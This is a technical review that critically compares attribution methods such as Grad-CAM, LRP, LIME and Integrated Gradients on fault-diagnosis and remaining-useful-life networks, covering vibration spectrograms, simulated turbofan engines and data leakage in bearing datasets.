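Audio researchers have changed the networks to deal with this. *Frequency Dynamic Convolutions for Sound Event Detection* (2025) and *Towards Understanding of Frequency Dependence on Sound Event Detection* (2025) argue for filters whose weights vary with frequency.

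Some maintenance engineers see the same property as an advantage. *Compound Fault Diagnosis for Train Transmission Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025) credits convolution with making its model robust to frequency shifts. Small shifts are harmless, since a shaft that slows from 25 to 24 turns a second moves the outer-ring line only from 80 to 77 Hz. But at 37.5 turns a second the outer-ring line is at 120 Hz, the same frequency as the inner-ring line at 25 turns a second. No filter can tell the two faults apart by frequency alone, so the frequencies have to be divided by the shaft speed, which puts the faults at 3.2 and 4.8 times the rotation rate.

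### A chirp with a known answer

Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, tested both kinds of frequency axis on machines whose speed changes. They computed spectra at many speeds and stacked them by speed to make a frequency-speed map. In this map, vibrations from rotating parts appear as sloping lines because their frequency rises with speed, while the machine's fixed resonances appear as lines of constant frequency. For the order-speed map, they divided every frequency by the rotation rate, so the rotating parts give lines of constant order and the resonances curve. They fed the spectra to their networks as vectors, so the filters slid along frequency, and dense layers at the end preserved information about position.

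They first built signals in which the difference between the two classes was known. Each signal contained a chirp, a sine wave whose frequency rises steadily, and two constant tones at higher frequencies. In one class they clipped the chirp, cutting off everything beyond ±0.7. Clipping a sine of height 1 at this level adds a tone with three times the frequency and about 11% of the height, plus weaker tones at higher multiples. It also changes the strength of the chirp's own line. A good map should highlight these differences and ignore the constant tones, which were the same in both classes.

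Mey and Neufeld could not apply Grad-CAM directly because they took its gradients at the softmax output, where extremely confident predictions left no usable gradient. They therefore trained the networks with label smoothing, which sets the target probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1. The factor $p(1-p)$, which scales the gradient, is about 475 times larger at a probability of 0.95 than at 99.99%. Taking the derivative of the score before the softmax would probably have avoided the problem without retraining.

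They compared Grad-CAM with LRP-Z, the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and with their own method, Global LIME. Global LIME replaces a band of frequencies in one class with the same band from the other class, which is more realistic than replacing it with zeros, and records how the predictions change over the whole dataset. The results depended heavily on the number of bands, so they averaged over many settings.

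The networks classified every test signal correctly. On the frequency-speed map, Grad-CAM correctly highlighted the chirp's harmonics and not the constant tones in the clipped class. For the normal class, it highlighted regions that seemed empty, especially above the constant tones. LRP-Z highlighted the harmonics but also the constant tones in both classes. Global LIME highlighted the band just above the chirp, where the distortion appears, for both classes, but it gives one broad explanation for the whole dataset and can't explain a single recording. Results on the order-speed maps were much the same.

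No method met all of Mey and Neufeld's conditions, which were to highlight what separates the classes, leave out what doesn't, and explain individual recordings.

They may have been too harsh on Grad-CAM for highlighting empty regions. They accepted Global LIME's highlight for the normal class because the network can recognise a normal signal by the absence of harmonics. Some of the regions Grad-CAM highlighted may also be where a clipped chirp would have had harmonics. They judged the maps by eye, but they could have tested this by adding a faint harmonic there and checking whether the prediction changed.

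The comparison is less certain because Mey and Neufeld drew Grad-CAM and LIME on a linear colour scale and LRP-Z on a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale that spans four powers of ten, a score of 1% of the maximum gets the colour at the middle of the scale. They acknowledge that the scale may be why LRP-Z seemed to mark the constant tones.

### The same methods on a motor

The next experiment used recordings of a motor-driven shaft with imbalances of several strengths as its speed rose gradually through its range. The network with frequency inputs classified 99.66% of the test data correctly, compared with a previous best of 98.2%. The network with order inputs was somewhat less accurate. An imbalance shakes a machine at its rotation rate, so the evidence should be on the lines whose frequency changes with speed.

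| Method | Frequency axis | Order axis |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | strong highlights on the lower speed-dependent lines for imbalance; little on the resonances | much weaker highlights on those lines |
| LRP-Z | mostly fixed resonances; the two classes look alike | clear highlights on the first and second orders for imbalance |
| Global LIME | below 500 Hz and near 2,000 Hz | mostly below the 10th order, with bands near the 14th, 17th and 24th |

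Grad-CAM ranked above LRP-Z when the picture's axis showed frequencies, but below it when the axis showed orders. Part of this reversal may be genuine, because each axis had its own trained network and the two networks may use different evidence. Either way, a ranking of methods from one kind of picture doesn't carry over to another.

Mey and Neufeld suggest using such maps to limit the input to the frequencies that matter. They did not check whether a network stays accurate without the regions that Global LIME scored at zero, which would also have been a good test of the map.

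### Spectrograms without time

On the motor, the highlighted lines at least fit the physics of the fault. Liefstingh and colleagues found the opposite on bearings. They trained two networks, with about 70,000 and 6.5 million weights, to sort half-second spectrograms of the Case Western recordings into 12 classes of fault location and size. The networks were 94.8% and 96.9% accurate, respectively. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted horizontal bands where the spectrograms were bright, which the researchers suspected were resonances of the test stand.

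They checked this by altering the spectrograms and rerunning the trained networks. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced every row with its average, which erases all change over time but keeps the average strength of each frequency. It collapsed when they scaled every row to the same energy, which keeps the changes over time but removes the differences in energy between frequencies. They concluded that the networks had learned an average frequency profile for each class, shaped mainly by how the stand and its sensors respond to vibration.

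The first result is the stronger evidence, because the collapse, like any fall in a deletion test, might only mean that the altered pictures were unlike those the network was trained on. But at 94 frames a second, the pictures could hardly show the rate of impacts along the time axis, so averaging the rows removed little information about it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network would ignore the fault frequency in a picture that displayed it well. The pictures could show slower changes, such as an inner-ring crack knocking harder each time the shaft carries it through the loaded side of the bearing, about 30 times a second, but the networks didn't need those.

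One network also classified a spectrogram of pure random noise as an outer-ring fault with high confidence. The Grad-CAM maps for a given fault grouped by sensor position, so the networks seem to have learned a separate profile for each position rather than the fault common to all of them.

Liefstingh and colleagues repeated the experiment with SKF's own recordings of outer rings with grooves from 0.1 to 8 millimetres long, and the two alterations had the same effects. This is a weaker test because neither network recognised the undamaged bearing.

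A resonance can shift when a bearing is damaged, so these profiles may contain information about the fault. But like the ringing bands that Holzapfel and colleagues extracted, they probably won't carry over to another machine. The near-perfect scores that make spectrograms attractive don't measure how well the profiles transfer between machines.

Grad-CAM was useful here because the researchers tested what its maps suggested. *FaultGPT* (2025), a system that answers questions about industrial faults, instead uses Grad-CAM heatmaps of time-frequency images to train the part that extracts fault details. If those heatmaps mark the resonances of a test stand, the system will learn to detect those resonances.

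### Pictures in which both axes are time

Spectrograms are not the only encoding. Wang and Oates (2015), in *Spatially Encoding Temporal Correlations to Classify Temporal Data Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced two that turn *n* readings into an *n* × *n* picture. For the Gramian angular summation field (GASF), software rescales the readings to lie between −1 and 1 and gives the pixel in row *m* and column *n* the value

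$$y_{mn} = x_m x_n - \sqrt{1-x_m^2}\,\sqrt{1-x_n^2}$$

The Markov transition field (MTF) sorts the readings into bands from low to high and counts how often a reading in one band is followed directly by a reading in another. Pixel (*m*, *n*) is the frequency of steps from the band of reading *m* to the band of reading *n*, and it doesn't describe anything that happened between those two readings.

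In both pictures, each pixel represents a pair of moments, so neither has a frequency axis. A highlight at row 20 and column 200 concerns how reading 20 relates to reading 200, and an engineer has to work out what that means for the machine. The GASF is also symmetric, so it contains every pair twice, and Grad-CAM may score the two copies differently. *Motif Difference Field* (2020), which introduced another picture with duplicates, averages the two copies' Grad-CAM scores.

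Occlusion has a worse problem because each reading affects a full row and a full column, or 447 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture. Covering a square patch therefore leaves every reading visible elsewhere and creates a picture that no recording could produce.

Losi, Venturini and colleagues (2025), in *Encoding Multivariate Time Series of Gas Turbine Data as Images*, applied both encodings to data from ten real gas turbines. The data covered 150 days of normal operation, with one reading a minute from each of 20 sensors. They added artificial spikes to some of the sensors' readings and split the data into 224-minute windows. Each sensor became one layer of a 20-layer image, which turned a window's 4,480 readings into about a million pixels. Two image networks, VGG-19 and the much smaller SqueezeNet, classified each window by whether it contained spikes. For comparison, a temporal convolutional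 network about the size of SqueezeNet did the same using the raw series.

These are the accuracies, where guessing scores 0.50. In the first three rows the spikes hit varying sets of sensors at different moments:

| Spikes | Raw series | VGG-19, GASF | SqueezeNet, MTF | VGG-19, MTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1% high, in 1% of minutes | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.525 |
| up to 1% high, in 10% of minutes | 0.501 | 0.574 | 0.773 | 0.930 |
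| up to 4% high, in 10% of minutes | 0.532 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| up to 4% high, in 10% of minutes, all 16 exhaust temperatures at once | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Losi and colleagues conclude that images are clearly superior. The encoding helped these networks, but a picture computed from the readings can't contain more information than the readings do. The raw-series network stayed at chance even though isolated spikes appeared in a tenth of the minutes, so it probably failed to train well. Two recurrent networks did even worse, at about 45%. A fairer comparison would give a network the change from each reading to the next, where a spike stands out without any picture.

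They then explained one faulty window with occlusion, Grad-CAM and gradient saliency. All three maps put the most important pixels in the upper right of the MTF picture, and the researchers took the agreement as a sign that this region mattered. The upper right pairs early minutes with late ones but doesn't show which minute had a spike. Each Grad-CAM position also covers a block of 16 by 16 minutes and merges all 20 sensors.

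Losi and colleagues inserted every spike themselves, so they knew its exact minute and sensor. They could have scored the maps against that record, but they compared them only by eye.

### Scoring the maps when the picture changes

Ismail and colleagues found in 2020 that maps became clearer when an image network processed a table of sensor readings as a picture, though accuracy often fell. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) varied only how the picture was drawn. They trained two identical image networks on drawings of single heartbeats to detect a dangerous delay in the heart's electrical recovery. One network received a plain black trace, and the other received the same trace with the area under the relevant stretch coloured according to a clinical risk rule.

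They tested both on patients from another study. The coloured version was better at ranking risky heartbeats above safe ones, with an area under the curve of 0.90 against 0.72. Its maps were also more stable for all eight explanation methods and fell more often on the relevant stretch for seven of them. That last improvement is partly expected, because the colour covers the same stretch that counts as the correct location.

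The coloured network's maps also scored much higher on faithfulness, with a median score for occlusion of 0.82 against −0.63, but this advantage disappeared on the 20 risky heartbeats that both networks recognised, and for three methods it reversed. Faithfulness was high mainly for heartbeats that a network classified correctly, and the coloured network classified more heartbeats correctly. Comparing a raw-signal network with a spectrogram network on machine data raises the same problem, because the more accurate network's explanations will tend to look more faithful. The comparison is fair only on recordings that both networks classify correctly.

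Grad-CAM did badly with either drawing. Its median faithfulness was 0.003 with colour and 0.000 without, although its stability was above 0.99 in both cases. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute the low faithfulness to the coarse final layer, which is poorly suited to a thin drawn line. An engineer who applies Grad-CAM to a plotted temperature trace would be relying on the same combination of coarse layer and thin line.

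## How well do the maps hold up for remaining-life predictions?

The image networks in the last section, like most of the networks tested so far, chose from a list of classes. Explanation methods can also be applied to a predicted remaining life, and Selvaraju and colleagues stated that Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output. However, a high score on the map then has a different meaning.

### Forty cycles compared with what?

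A class score can be compared with the decision boundary, where the network would switch to another class, but a remaining-life prediction has no such natural reference point. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that the user has to supply one, and that the explanation should use the same unit as the prediction. They advise against applying methods built for classifiers to regression without adapting them.

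Scores in the same unit as the prediction are useful for maintenance. Suppose a network predicts 40 cycles for a worn engine and 125 for the same engine when it was new. With the new engine's window as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives scores that add up to −85 cycles. An engineer could see, for example, that the exhaust temperature accounts for 50 of the 85 lost cycles. The usual all-zero baseline on standardised data represents an average window. If the network predicts 90 cycles for that window, the scores add up to −50, and the exhaust temperature may get a different share.

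The reference value also affects how much of the lost life each part accounts for. Letzgus and colleagues show this with an auction, but it applies equally to an engine that lasts only as long as its weakest part. Suppose the compressor's condition allows 40 more cycles and the turbine's allows 90, so the network predicts 40. That is 85 cycles short of a reference of 125. The Shapley value, which averages each part's effect over the orders in which the parts could wear, assigns 67.5 of those cycles to the compressor and 17.5 to the turbine. A planner may instead ask why the engine won't reach an overhaul due in 80 cycles. The turbine would have lasted that long, so the compressor accounts for all 40 missing cycles.

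Another option is to replace regression with classification. *A Comparative Assessment of eXplainable AI Tools* (Amato, Ferraro and colleagues, 2024) divides the remaining life of hard disks into four classes, from "good" to "alert". This provides a class score to explain but loses the exact remaining life. Letzgus and colleagues also point out that many different functions share the same class boundary but differ elsewhere, so explaining the class can distort the explanation of the predicted remaining life.

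### The sign of wear

Grad-CAM needs more care because its final ReLU removes whatever lowers the output, which in a remaining-life predictor is the evidence of wear.

Suppose one filter responds to wear and another to steady running, with averaged gradients of −5 and +4 cycles per unit of response:

| Position in the window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the wear filter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
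| Response of the steady-running filter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 12 | 3 | −6 | −20 |
| Grad-CAM for remaining life | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM for lost life | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 |

The ordinary map is brightest where the engine looked healthiest and blank where it was wearing out. Explaining the life lost (125 minus the prediction) instead reverses every gradient and highlights the wear. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment. None of the studies below measured how much it matters in trained networks, which depends on how the networks divide the evidence between filters.

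Researchers have treated the sign of a contribution in different ways. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls the ReLU a heuristic but keeps it at the end of the calculation, because a positive Shapley value means a positive contribution. That is consistent, but in a network that predicts remaining life, a positive contribution is still a sign of health. *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2023) describes a Grad-CAM that uses an absolute value instead of the ReLU, for a network that estimates an object's rotation. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods, also ranks inputs by absolute score in regression, because positive and negative contributions both help determine the prediction.

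Taking the absolute value suits a rotation, where the direction of the error hardly matters. For the engine, it would give 12, 3, 6 and 20, so the map would be bright at both ends without showing which end indicates wear. Keeping the sign and using two colours would be better for maintenance.

### Five methods on simulated engines

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, compared five explanation methods on remaining-life predictions. Their data came from N-CMAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines that run from healthy to failed. The network had 16 convolutional layers and about 1.5 million weights, and its typical error was about 10 cycles. They had used it in an earlier competition entry that finished third. They explained its predictions for 256 windows it had not seen in training, each with 20 variables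 and 160 time steps.

The methods were gradient saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and a modified Grad-CAM. To Grad-CAM's usual weight, the average derivative over all *T* time steps and *C* channels, they added two terms:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{TC}\sum_{t,c}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(t,c)} + \beta\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(t,c)} + \sigma\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(t,c)}$$

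They call the β term the contribution of time and the σ term the contribution of the individual series, but the formula suggests the reverse. The β term averages over time, so it gives each sensor its own weight, while the σ term averages over sensors and gives each time step its own weight. If the derivatives are 1 for one sensor and 0 for another at every step, β = 0.9 raises the first sensor's weight from 0.5 to 1.4 and leaves the second at 0.5.

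The best setting they found was β = 0.9 and σ = 0, which they take as a sign that the time dimension deserves more weight. But unless their software differs from the formula, separate weights for the sensors helped instead. That would fit the weakness of XCM's maps, where using one shared weight per filter highlighted a channel that could not have mattered.

They kept Grad-CAM's ReLU, giving the original reason that only positive importance is of interest, and did not mention reversing the sign. If the software follows the formulas, their Grad-CAM maps show what made an engine look healthy. Their network also ends in a ReLU, which keeps it from predicting a negative life. When that ReLU cuts a prediction to zero, all the derivatives are zero too, so the gradient maps are blank for the engines whose predictions most need explaining. Taking the derivative just before the last ReLU would avoid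 this.

### Was Grad-CAM really the most robust?

They scored every method on eight measures, which they call proxies. The table gives the turbofan results for three of the methods. The version of LIME in the table replaces parts of the window with zeros.

| Proxy | What it measures | Gradient saliency | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | whether identical windows get identical maps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
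| Separability | whether different windows get different maps | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stability | rank correlation between distances among windows and distances among their maps | 0.055 | 0.554 | 0.653 |
| Selectivity | growth of the error as the top-scored readings are removed | 0.450 | 0.835 | 0.741 |
| Coherence | change in the error after removing the unimportant readings | 0.174 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
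| Completeness | error after that removal, divided by the error before | 0.972 | 1.017 | 0.947 |
| Congruence | standard deviation of coherence | 0.163 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| Acumen | how far an important reading drops in the ranking once altered | 0.516 | 0.753 | 0.435 |

Grad-CAM had the highest value on five of the eight measures, and Solís-Martín and colleagues concluded that it was the most robust method. On two of those five, identity and separability, it tied with other methods, and nearly any deterministic method would get the same score.

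Grad-CAM's high coherence and congruence probably also count against it. Coherence should be low, because removing readings that are truly unimportant should barely change the error. Congruence is a standard deviation, and a high value means that the effect varies widely from window to window. *Enhancing Explainability in Predictive Maintenance* (Ndao, Youness and colleagues, 2024) uses the same proxies and treats lower values as better for both. It also treats completeness as best when close to 1, and Grad-CAM's completeness was the lowest and the furthest from 1.

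The definitions of these measures are unsettled. In *DiffLIME* (2025), the same three researchers describe coherence as the loss of confidence after removing the *relevant* readings, so a high value is good. If they used the same procedure in 2023, Grad-CAM's completeness of 0.947 would mean that the network became slightly more accurate, on average, after losing the readings that supposedly mattered most.

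Coherence has a further flaw under either definition, because it measures the change in error rather than the change in prediction. Suppose an engine has 40 cycles left and the network predicts 60. If removing some readings changes the prediction to 20, the error is 20 cycles before and after. Coherence is then 0 and completeness is 1, as if the readings had no effect, although removing them moved the prediction by 40 cycles.

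On the remaining metric, stability, Grad-CAM leads gradient saliency by a very large margin, but its high stability may come partly from its maps resembling the input. Its best results came from the second of the 16 convolutional layers, whose feature maps are lightly filtered versions of the input window, so a weighted sum of them may well resemble the window. An exact copy of the window would score a perfect 1 on stability, because the distances between copies equal the distances between windows. It would also score perfectly on identity and separability, although it has nothing to do with the network. Scoring such a copy alongside the five methods would have shown how much the resemblance contributes to Grad-CAM's stability.

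### Which layer?

Maps for photographs usually come from the last convolutional layer. On the engines, Solís-Martín and colleagues found that stability, selectivity, coherence and separability fell as they used deeper layers, while completeness, congruence and acumen rose. They suggest that deep layers score large groups of readings together, so an important group can include readings that don't matter.

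That explanation is reasonable, and this is one of the few attempts to measure the choice of layer on machine data. But which layer is "best" depends on how the proxies are combined. If low coherence and low congruence counted as good, coherence would favor deep layers and congruence would favor early ones. The results show that the last layer shouldn't be chosen automatically, but they don't establish that an early layer gives more faithful maps.

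Grad-CAM also had many more chances to score well than the other methods. The paper reports the best of up to 1,936 versions, made by trying 11 values each of β and σ on every layer. Gradient saliency had one version, and LIME and SHAP were each tried with five kinds of replacement value. The paper does not describe a separate set of windows for choosing the best Grad-CAM version.

### Two more datasets

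In the journal version of the paper, Solís-Martín and colleagues added two datasets. One came from bearings run on a test stand under heavy load until their vibration passed a fixed limit, and the other from 47 fast-charged batteries. The third layer worked best for the bearings and the first for the batteries, and the best β and σ changed as well. Someone explaining predictions for a new machine would therefore have to search for these settings again, using proxies whose meaning is in dispute.

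The bearing windows were also very short. Each covered a hundredth of a second (256 readings at 25,600 a second), in which a shaft at 1,800 revolutions per minute completes less than a third of a turn. The example bearing used earlier would produce about one outer-ring impact in that time, so no map of such a window could show a fault frequency. The network's estimates of remaining life probably depended largely on how strong the vibration was.

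The journal version adds a total, the plain average of the eight proxies. The table compares it with a recalculated total that counts low coherence and low congruence as good, by subtracting each from 1, and scores completeness by its distance from 1. Each cell gives the published total, then the recalculated one:

| Method | Bearings | Batteries | Turbofans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.542 / 0.723 | 0.554 / 0.756 | 0.638 / 0.797 |
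| LIME, replacing with zeros | 0.526 / 0.761 | 0.572 / 0.728 | 0.683 / 0.852 |
| LIME, replacing with ones | 0.529 / 0.729 | 0.542 / 0.761 | 0.558 / 0.721 |

Grad-CAM had the highest published total only on the bearing data. It did not have the highest recalculated total on any dataset, though the gap on the battery data is tiny. Neither set of totals deserves much trust, because averaging a correlation, a ratio and a standard deviation has no clear meaning. On the battery data, coherence and completeness also add up to almost exactly 1 for nearly every method, so the totals for those methods don't reflect their differences on either measure.

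### What preprocessing does to the scores

Replacing values with zeros also meant something different on each dataset. Solís-Martín and colleagues divided the bearing vibrations by a constant, so zero was no vibration. They rescaled the battery readings to run from 0 to 1, so zero was the lowest value in the training data. They standardised the engine variables, so zero was the average. Some of the differences in results between datasets may come from this choice alone.

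Ndao and colleagues tested three other preprocessing choices, using an LSTM and C-MAPSS, the older NASA simulation of turbofan engines. They varied how strongly they smoothed the signals, the window length, and the cap on remaining life. A cap of, say, 125 cycles replaces any longer remaining life with 125, because a nearly new engine shows little wear. They ran 120 trials across the combinations, training a new network for each, and scored explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and L2X, which selects the most informative inputs.

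The smallest typical error, 9.8 cycles, came from a network with a window of 60 cycles and a cap of 100. Ndao and colleagues preferred one with a window of 40 and the same cap, which had a typical error of 10.1 cycles but did better on a standard score that penalises overestimates of remaining life more than underestimates. The low cap may explain part of both results, since it removes the largest errors a network can make on healthy engines. Smoothing and the cap hardly changed the stability of the explanations. KernelSHAP's scores varied most across the trials, and LIME and KernelSHAP scored better on average than L2X at every setting. The choice of explanation method seems to matter more than the preprocessing, at least for this network and dataset. None of the three methods uses gradients, so this may not hold for Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients.

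They also found that coherence and congruence rose and fell together and moved in the opposite direction to completeness and acumen, while stability sometimes conflicted with the proxies it should agree with. Ndao and colleagues describe acumen differently from the 2023 paper. They call it a test of whether an important variable stays important after it is altered, but the formula, which they copied from that paper, rewards a variable for becoming unimportant.

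Ndao and colleagues used LIME, L2X and KernelSHAP to find the four most influential sensors for one engine, and got three different lists. LIME and L2X both included exhaust temperature, but KernelSHAP did not, and no sensor appeared on all three lists. Kundu and Hoque, who study the same task, call this the disagreement problem. Ndao and colleagues responded by scoring the methods, but that would resolve the disagreement only if the scores agreed with each other.

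### Deleting readings and retraining

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested the maps more directly in *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (October 2026), by deleting the highlighted readings and measuring how many cycles the prediction moved. They trained a small CNN, an LSTM and a Transformer on C-MAPSS, with 30-cycle windows and remaining life capped at 125 cycles. The networks were ordinary rather than record-setting, with typical errors of 18.7, 15.5 and 16.1 cycles respectively on the simplest subset, which has one operating condition and one kind of fault.

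They explained the LSTM with Integrated Gradients and with occlusion, which set three consecutive readings of one sensor to zero at a time. From the Transformer they took the attention weights, the numbers that determine how much its last time step draws on each of the others. The results are for 40 test engines:

| Method | Network | Change after deleting the top 20% (cycles) | Gap after restoring only the top 20% (cycles) | Agreement under noise | Agreement between two trainings |
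|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.981 | 0.634 |
| Occlusion | LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.980 | 0.559 |
| Attention | Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.982 | not measured |

The agreement figures are rank correlations between maps. The noise test added random variation equal to a twentieth of each channel's normal spread. All three maps passed equally well, so the test could not distinguish the two maps that moved the prediction by 35 cycles from the one that moved it by 13. The paper describes the noise level as a convention, not a measurement from real sensors.

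Retraining changed the maps much more. The two LSTMs had the same design and data and differed only in the random start of their training, yet their maps agreed at 0.63 and 0.56. The paper describes the maps as usable but not interchangeable. The highlighted sensors could therefore change after a routine retraining even if nothing had happened to the engine. With only two training runs, the size of the effect is uncertain.

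*FlowBatt* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a CNN that predicts battery degradation and whose accuracy depended on its starting weights. Grad-CAM maps of the most accurate version covered a broad range of charging cycles, including the later ones that best indicate wear, unlike those of the least accurate version. In this case the maps differed along with accuracy, so they were at least a useful clue to a badly trained network, although the comparison was made by eye and only between the two extremes.

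### How much does 35 cycles prove?

A change of 35 cycles is large on a scale that stops at 125. But Nguyen and colleagues deleted readings by setting them to zero, which is also the baseline for Integrated Gradients and the replacement value for occlusion. Both maps therefore estimate the effect of setting readings to zero, which is also what the test measures. Replacing readings with values from a healthy engine could give a different result.

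They also ran no random control. Deleting a random 20% of the readings would change the prediction too, and without knowing by how much, we can't tell how much of the 35-cycle change is due to the map. They don't report the direction of the change either. *BEExAI* notes that deletion in regression can move the output either way. Replacing readings with averages would probably raise the predicted life of an engine near failure, while for a new engine any large change would have to be a decrease.

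The control matters most for the two subsets with six operating conditions. On these subsets, deleting occlusion's top 20% moved the prediction by 61 and 52 cycles, against 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients. But the sensors were standardised over all the conditions together, so a zero stands for an average over six flight regimes and may match none of them. Part of the larger movement may be the LSTM's reaction to readings that no engine produces. Ndao and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the readings for each condition separately.

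For the three engines nearest failure, Integrated Gradients concentrated on static pressure, exhaust temperature and other readings related to the high-pressure compressor, the part that fails in this subset. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly treat these maps as illustrations, not evidence. Even a faithful map might not identify the failing part, because the network can predict remaining life without representing that part. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* that the internal features of such networks typically encode remaining life rather than the state of any one component.

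Their alternative is a model that estimates each component's health, converts it to damage, and then combines the damage into a remaining life. They freeze the health estimates before the last stage of training so that training for accurate life predictions can't distort them. On N-CMAPSS, the model had a typical error of 11.5 cycles across all failure modes with only 333 adjustable parameters. An engineer can read its component estimates directly, without a map.

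### Attention as an explanation

Attention weights are popular as explanations because the network already computes them. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) shows them for five engines. For each engine, the highest weights fall on the last five to ten of 30 time steps, which the paper presents as a "principled" explanation for maintenance engineers.

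The pattern is plausible, since wear accelerates towards the end, but an engineer can learn little about a particular engine from a map that looks the same for every engine. In a network of this design, the weights apply to summaries that a recurrent layer computes. Each summary already combines readings from other time steps, so a high weight on the last step doesn't mean that the network relied on the last readings.

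Nguyen and colleagues recommend attention only for visualisation, not for identifying a sensor, because their attention map gives every sensor the same score at a given time step. This advice is sound, but their deletion figures support it less than they seem to. The 13-cycle figure for attention came from a Transformer and the 35-cycle figure for Integrated Gradients from an LSTM, and the two networks may react differently to deleted readings. The deletions also removed different kinds of data. Because all the sensors at one time step tie, deleting the top 20% of an attention map removes about six whole cycles and leaves the other 24 intact. Deleting the top 20% of an Integrated Gradients map can remove one sensor's readings across the whole window, which a network can't make up for from neighbouring cycles. A fair comparison would have applied Integrated Gradients to the Transformer and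 averaged its scores over the sensors.

### Two studies that don't meet

The 2023 results favour Grad-CAM and the 2026 results favour Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but the two studies can't be combined into one ranking because they share no explanation method. Nguyen and colleagues trained a CNN, which would have allowed Grad-CAM, but reported no maps for that network. The inputs also differ, since a window in the 2023 turbofan data covers 160 time steps within a flight, while a window in C-MAPSS has one row per flight and covers 30 flights.

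The stability figures of 0.653 for Grad-CAM and 0.98 for Integrated Gradients are not directly comparable, because the 2023 figure comes from comparing maps of different windows and the 2026 figure from comparing maps of one window before and after a small disturbance. Other papers define stability differently. Amato and colleagues report it as the percentage of cases that pass a test, 95.5% for LIME and 85.5% for SHAP, and in *DiffLIME* a lower value is better.

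The deletion scores aren't comparable either. Selectivity measures how the error changes as readings are deleted, while Nguyen and colleagues measure how the prediction changes. When a network overestimates an engine's life, deleting the readings that caused the overestimate reduces the error. A map that correctly identified those readings would do well on Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 test and badly on the 2023 selectivity test.

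## What use are the maps in a plant?

Faithfulness and stability scores don't show whether anyone works better with a map than without one. A developer might use maps to catch a network that has learned to recognize the test stand instead of the fault, or to decide how to improve the network. A technician might use them to find a fault sooner. Researchers could test these uses by measuring an outcome, but few have.

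### One bearing in both training and test

In the Case Western recordings, each combination of fault type, pit size and mounting position comes from one physical bearing, which the experimenters ran at four motor loads. The healthy recordings come from a single pair of bearings. If a researcher cuts the recordings into windows and shuffles them, pieces of the same ten-second recording end up in both the training and the test set. Even if the researcher trains on some loads and tests on another, both sets contain the same bearings. A network can then score well by recognising each bearing and remembering its label. This is a form of data leakage, in which the network uses a link between inputs and answers that exists only in the dataset.

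The review *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025) warns that the Case Western data were not made for machine learning and that careless use can produce meaningless scores. Such use is still common. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight had split the data at random, nine had split it by operating condition, and one didn't describe its split. The 17 that described their splits all reported scores above 97%.

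In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when the test bearings were kept out of training. Excluding those bearings also leaves fewer to learn from, which could explain some of the fall. Vieira and colleagues therefore trained each network once and changed only the test recordings. The table gives their results for networks that read the raw waveform. The score is the chance that a network ranks a recording with a given fault above one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

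| Test recordings | Case Western | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 63.2% | 54.3% | 87.3% |
| Training bearings in a new condition | 100.0% | 86.9% | 90.2% |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 100.0% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

The Ottawa dataset has 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy and then with a weak and a strong fault. In the middle row for this dataset, leaked recordings replaced only part of the test set, so 90.2% understates the effect of leakage.

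The Case Western fall may also have other causes, because the unseen bearings had pits of a different size and each network was trained on only three recordings. But in a separate experiment, with 12 faulty bearings in training and tuned settings, the best neural network still reached only 75%. A random forest, a much simpler model using standard vibration statistics and the strength of the fault frequencies, reached 85%. Leakage can therefore also lead developers to choose the wrong model, since it raises the scores of the models that memorise best.

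### Would a map have revealed it?

Attribution maps have exposed this kind of shortcut in image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, a line of text characteristic of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed the tags in the collection of 9,963 images until a relevance map highlighted one.

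A source tag is easy to spot because it sits in its own corner of the picture and obviously isn't a horse, but an individual bearing's signature overlaps with the fault's. Suppose a pitted bearing rings at 3.4 kHz in its housing. A faithful map would highlight 3.4 kHz whether the network had learned how pitted bearings ring in general or only how this one rings. To tell these apart, the developer needs a second bearing with the same fault, and measuring accuracy on that bearing is a more direct test than any map.

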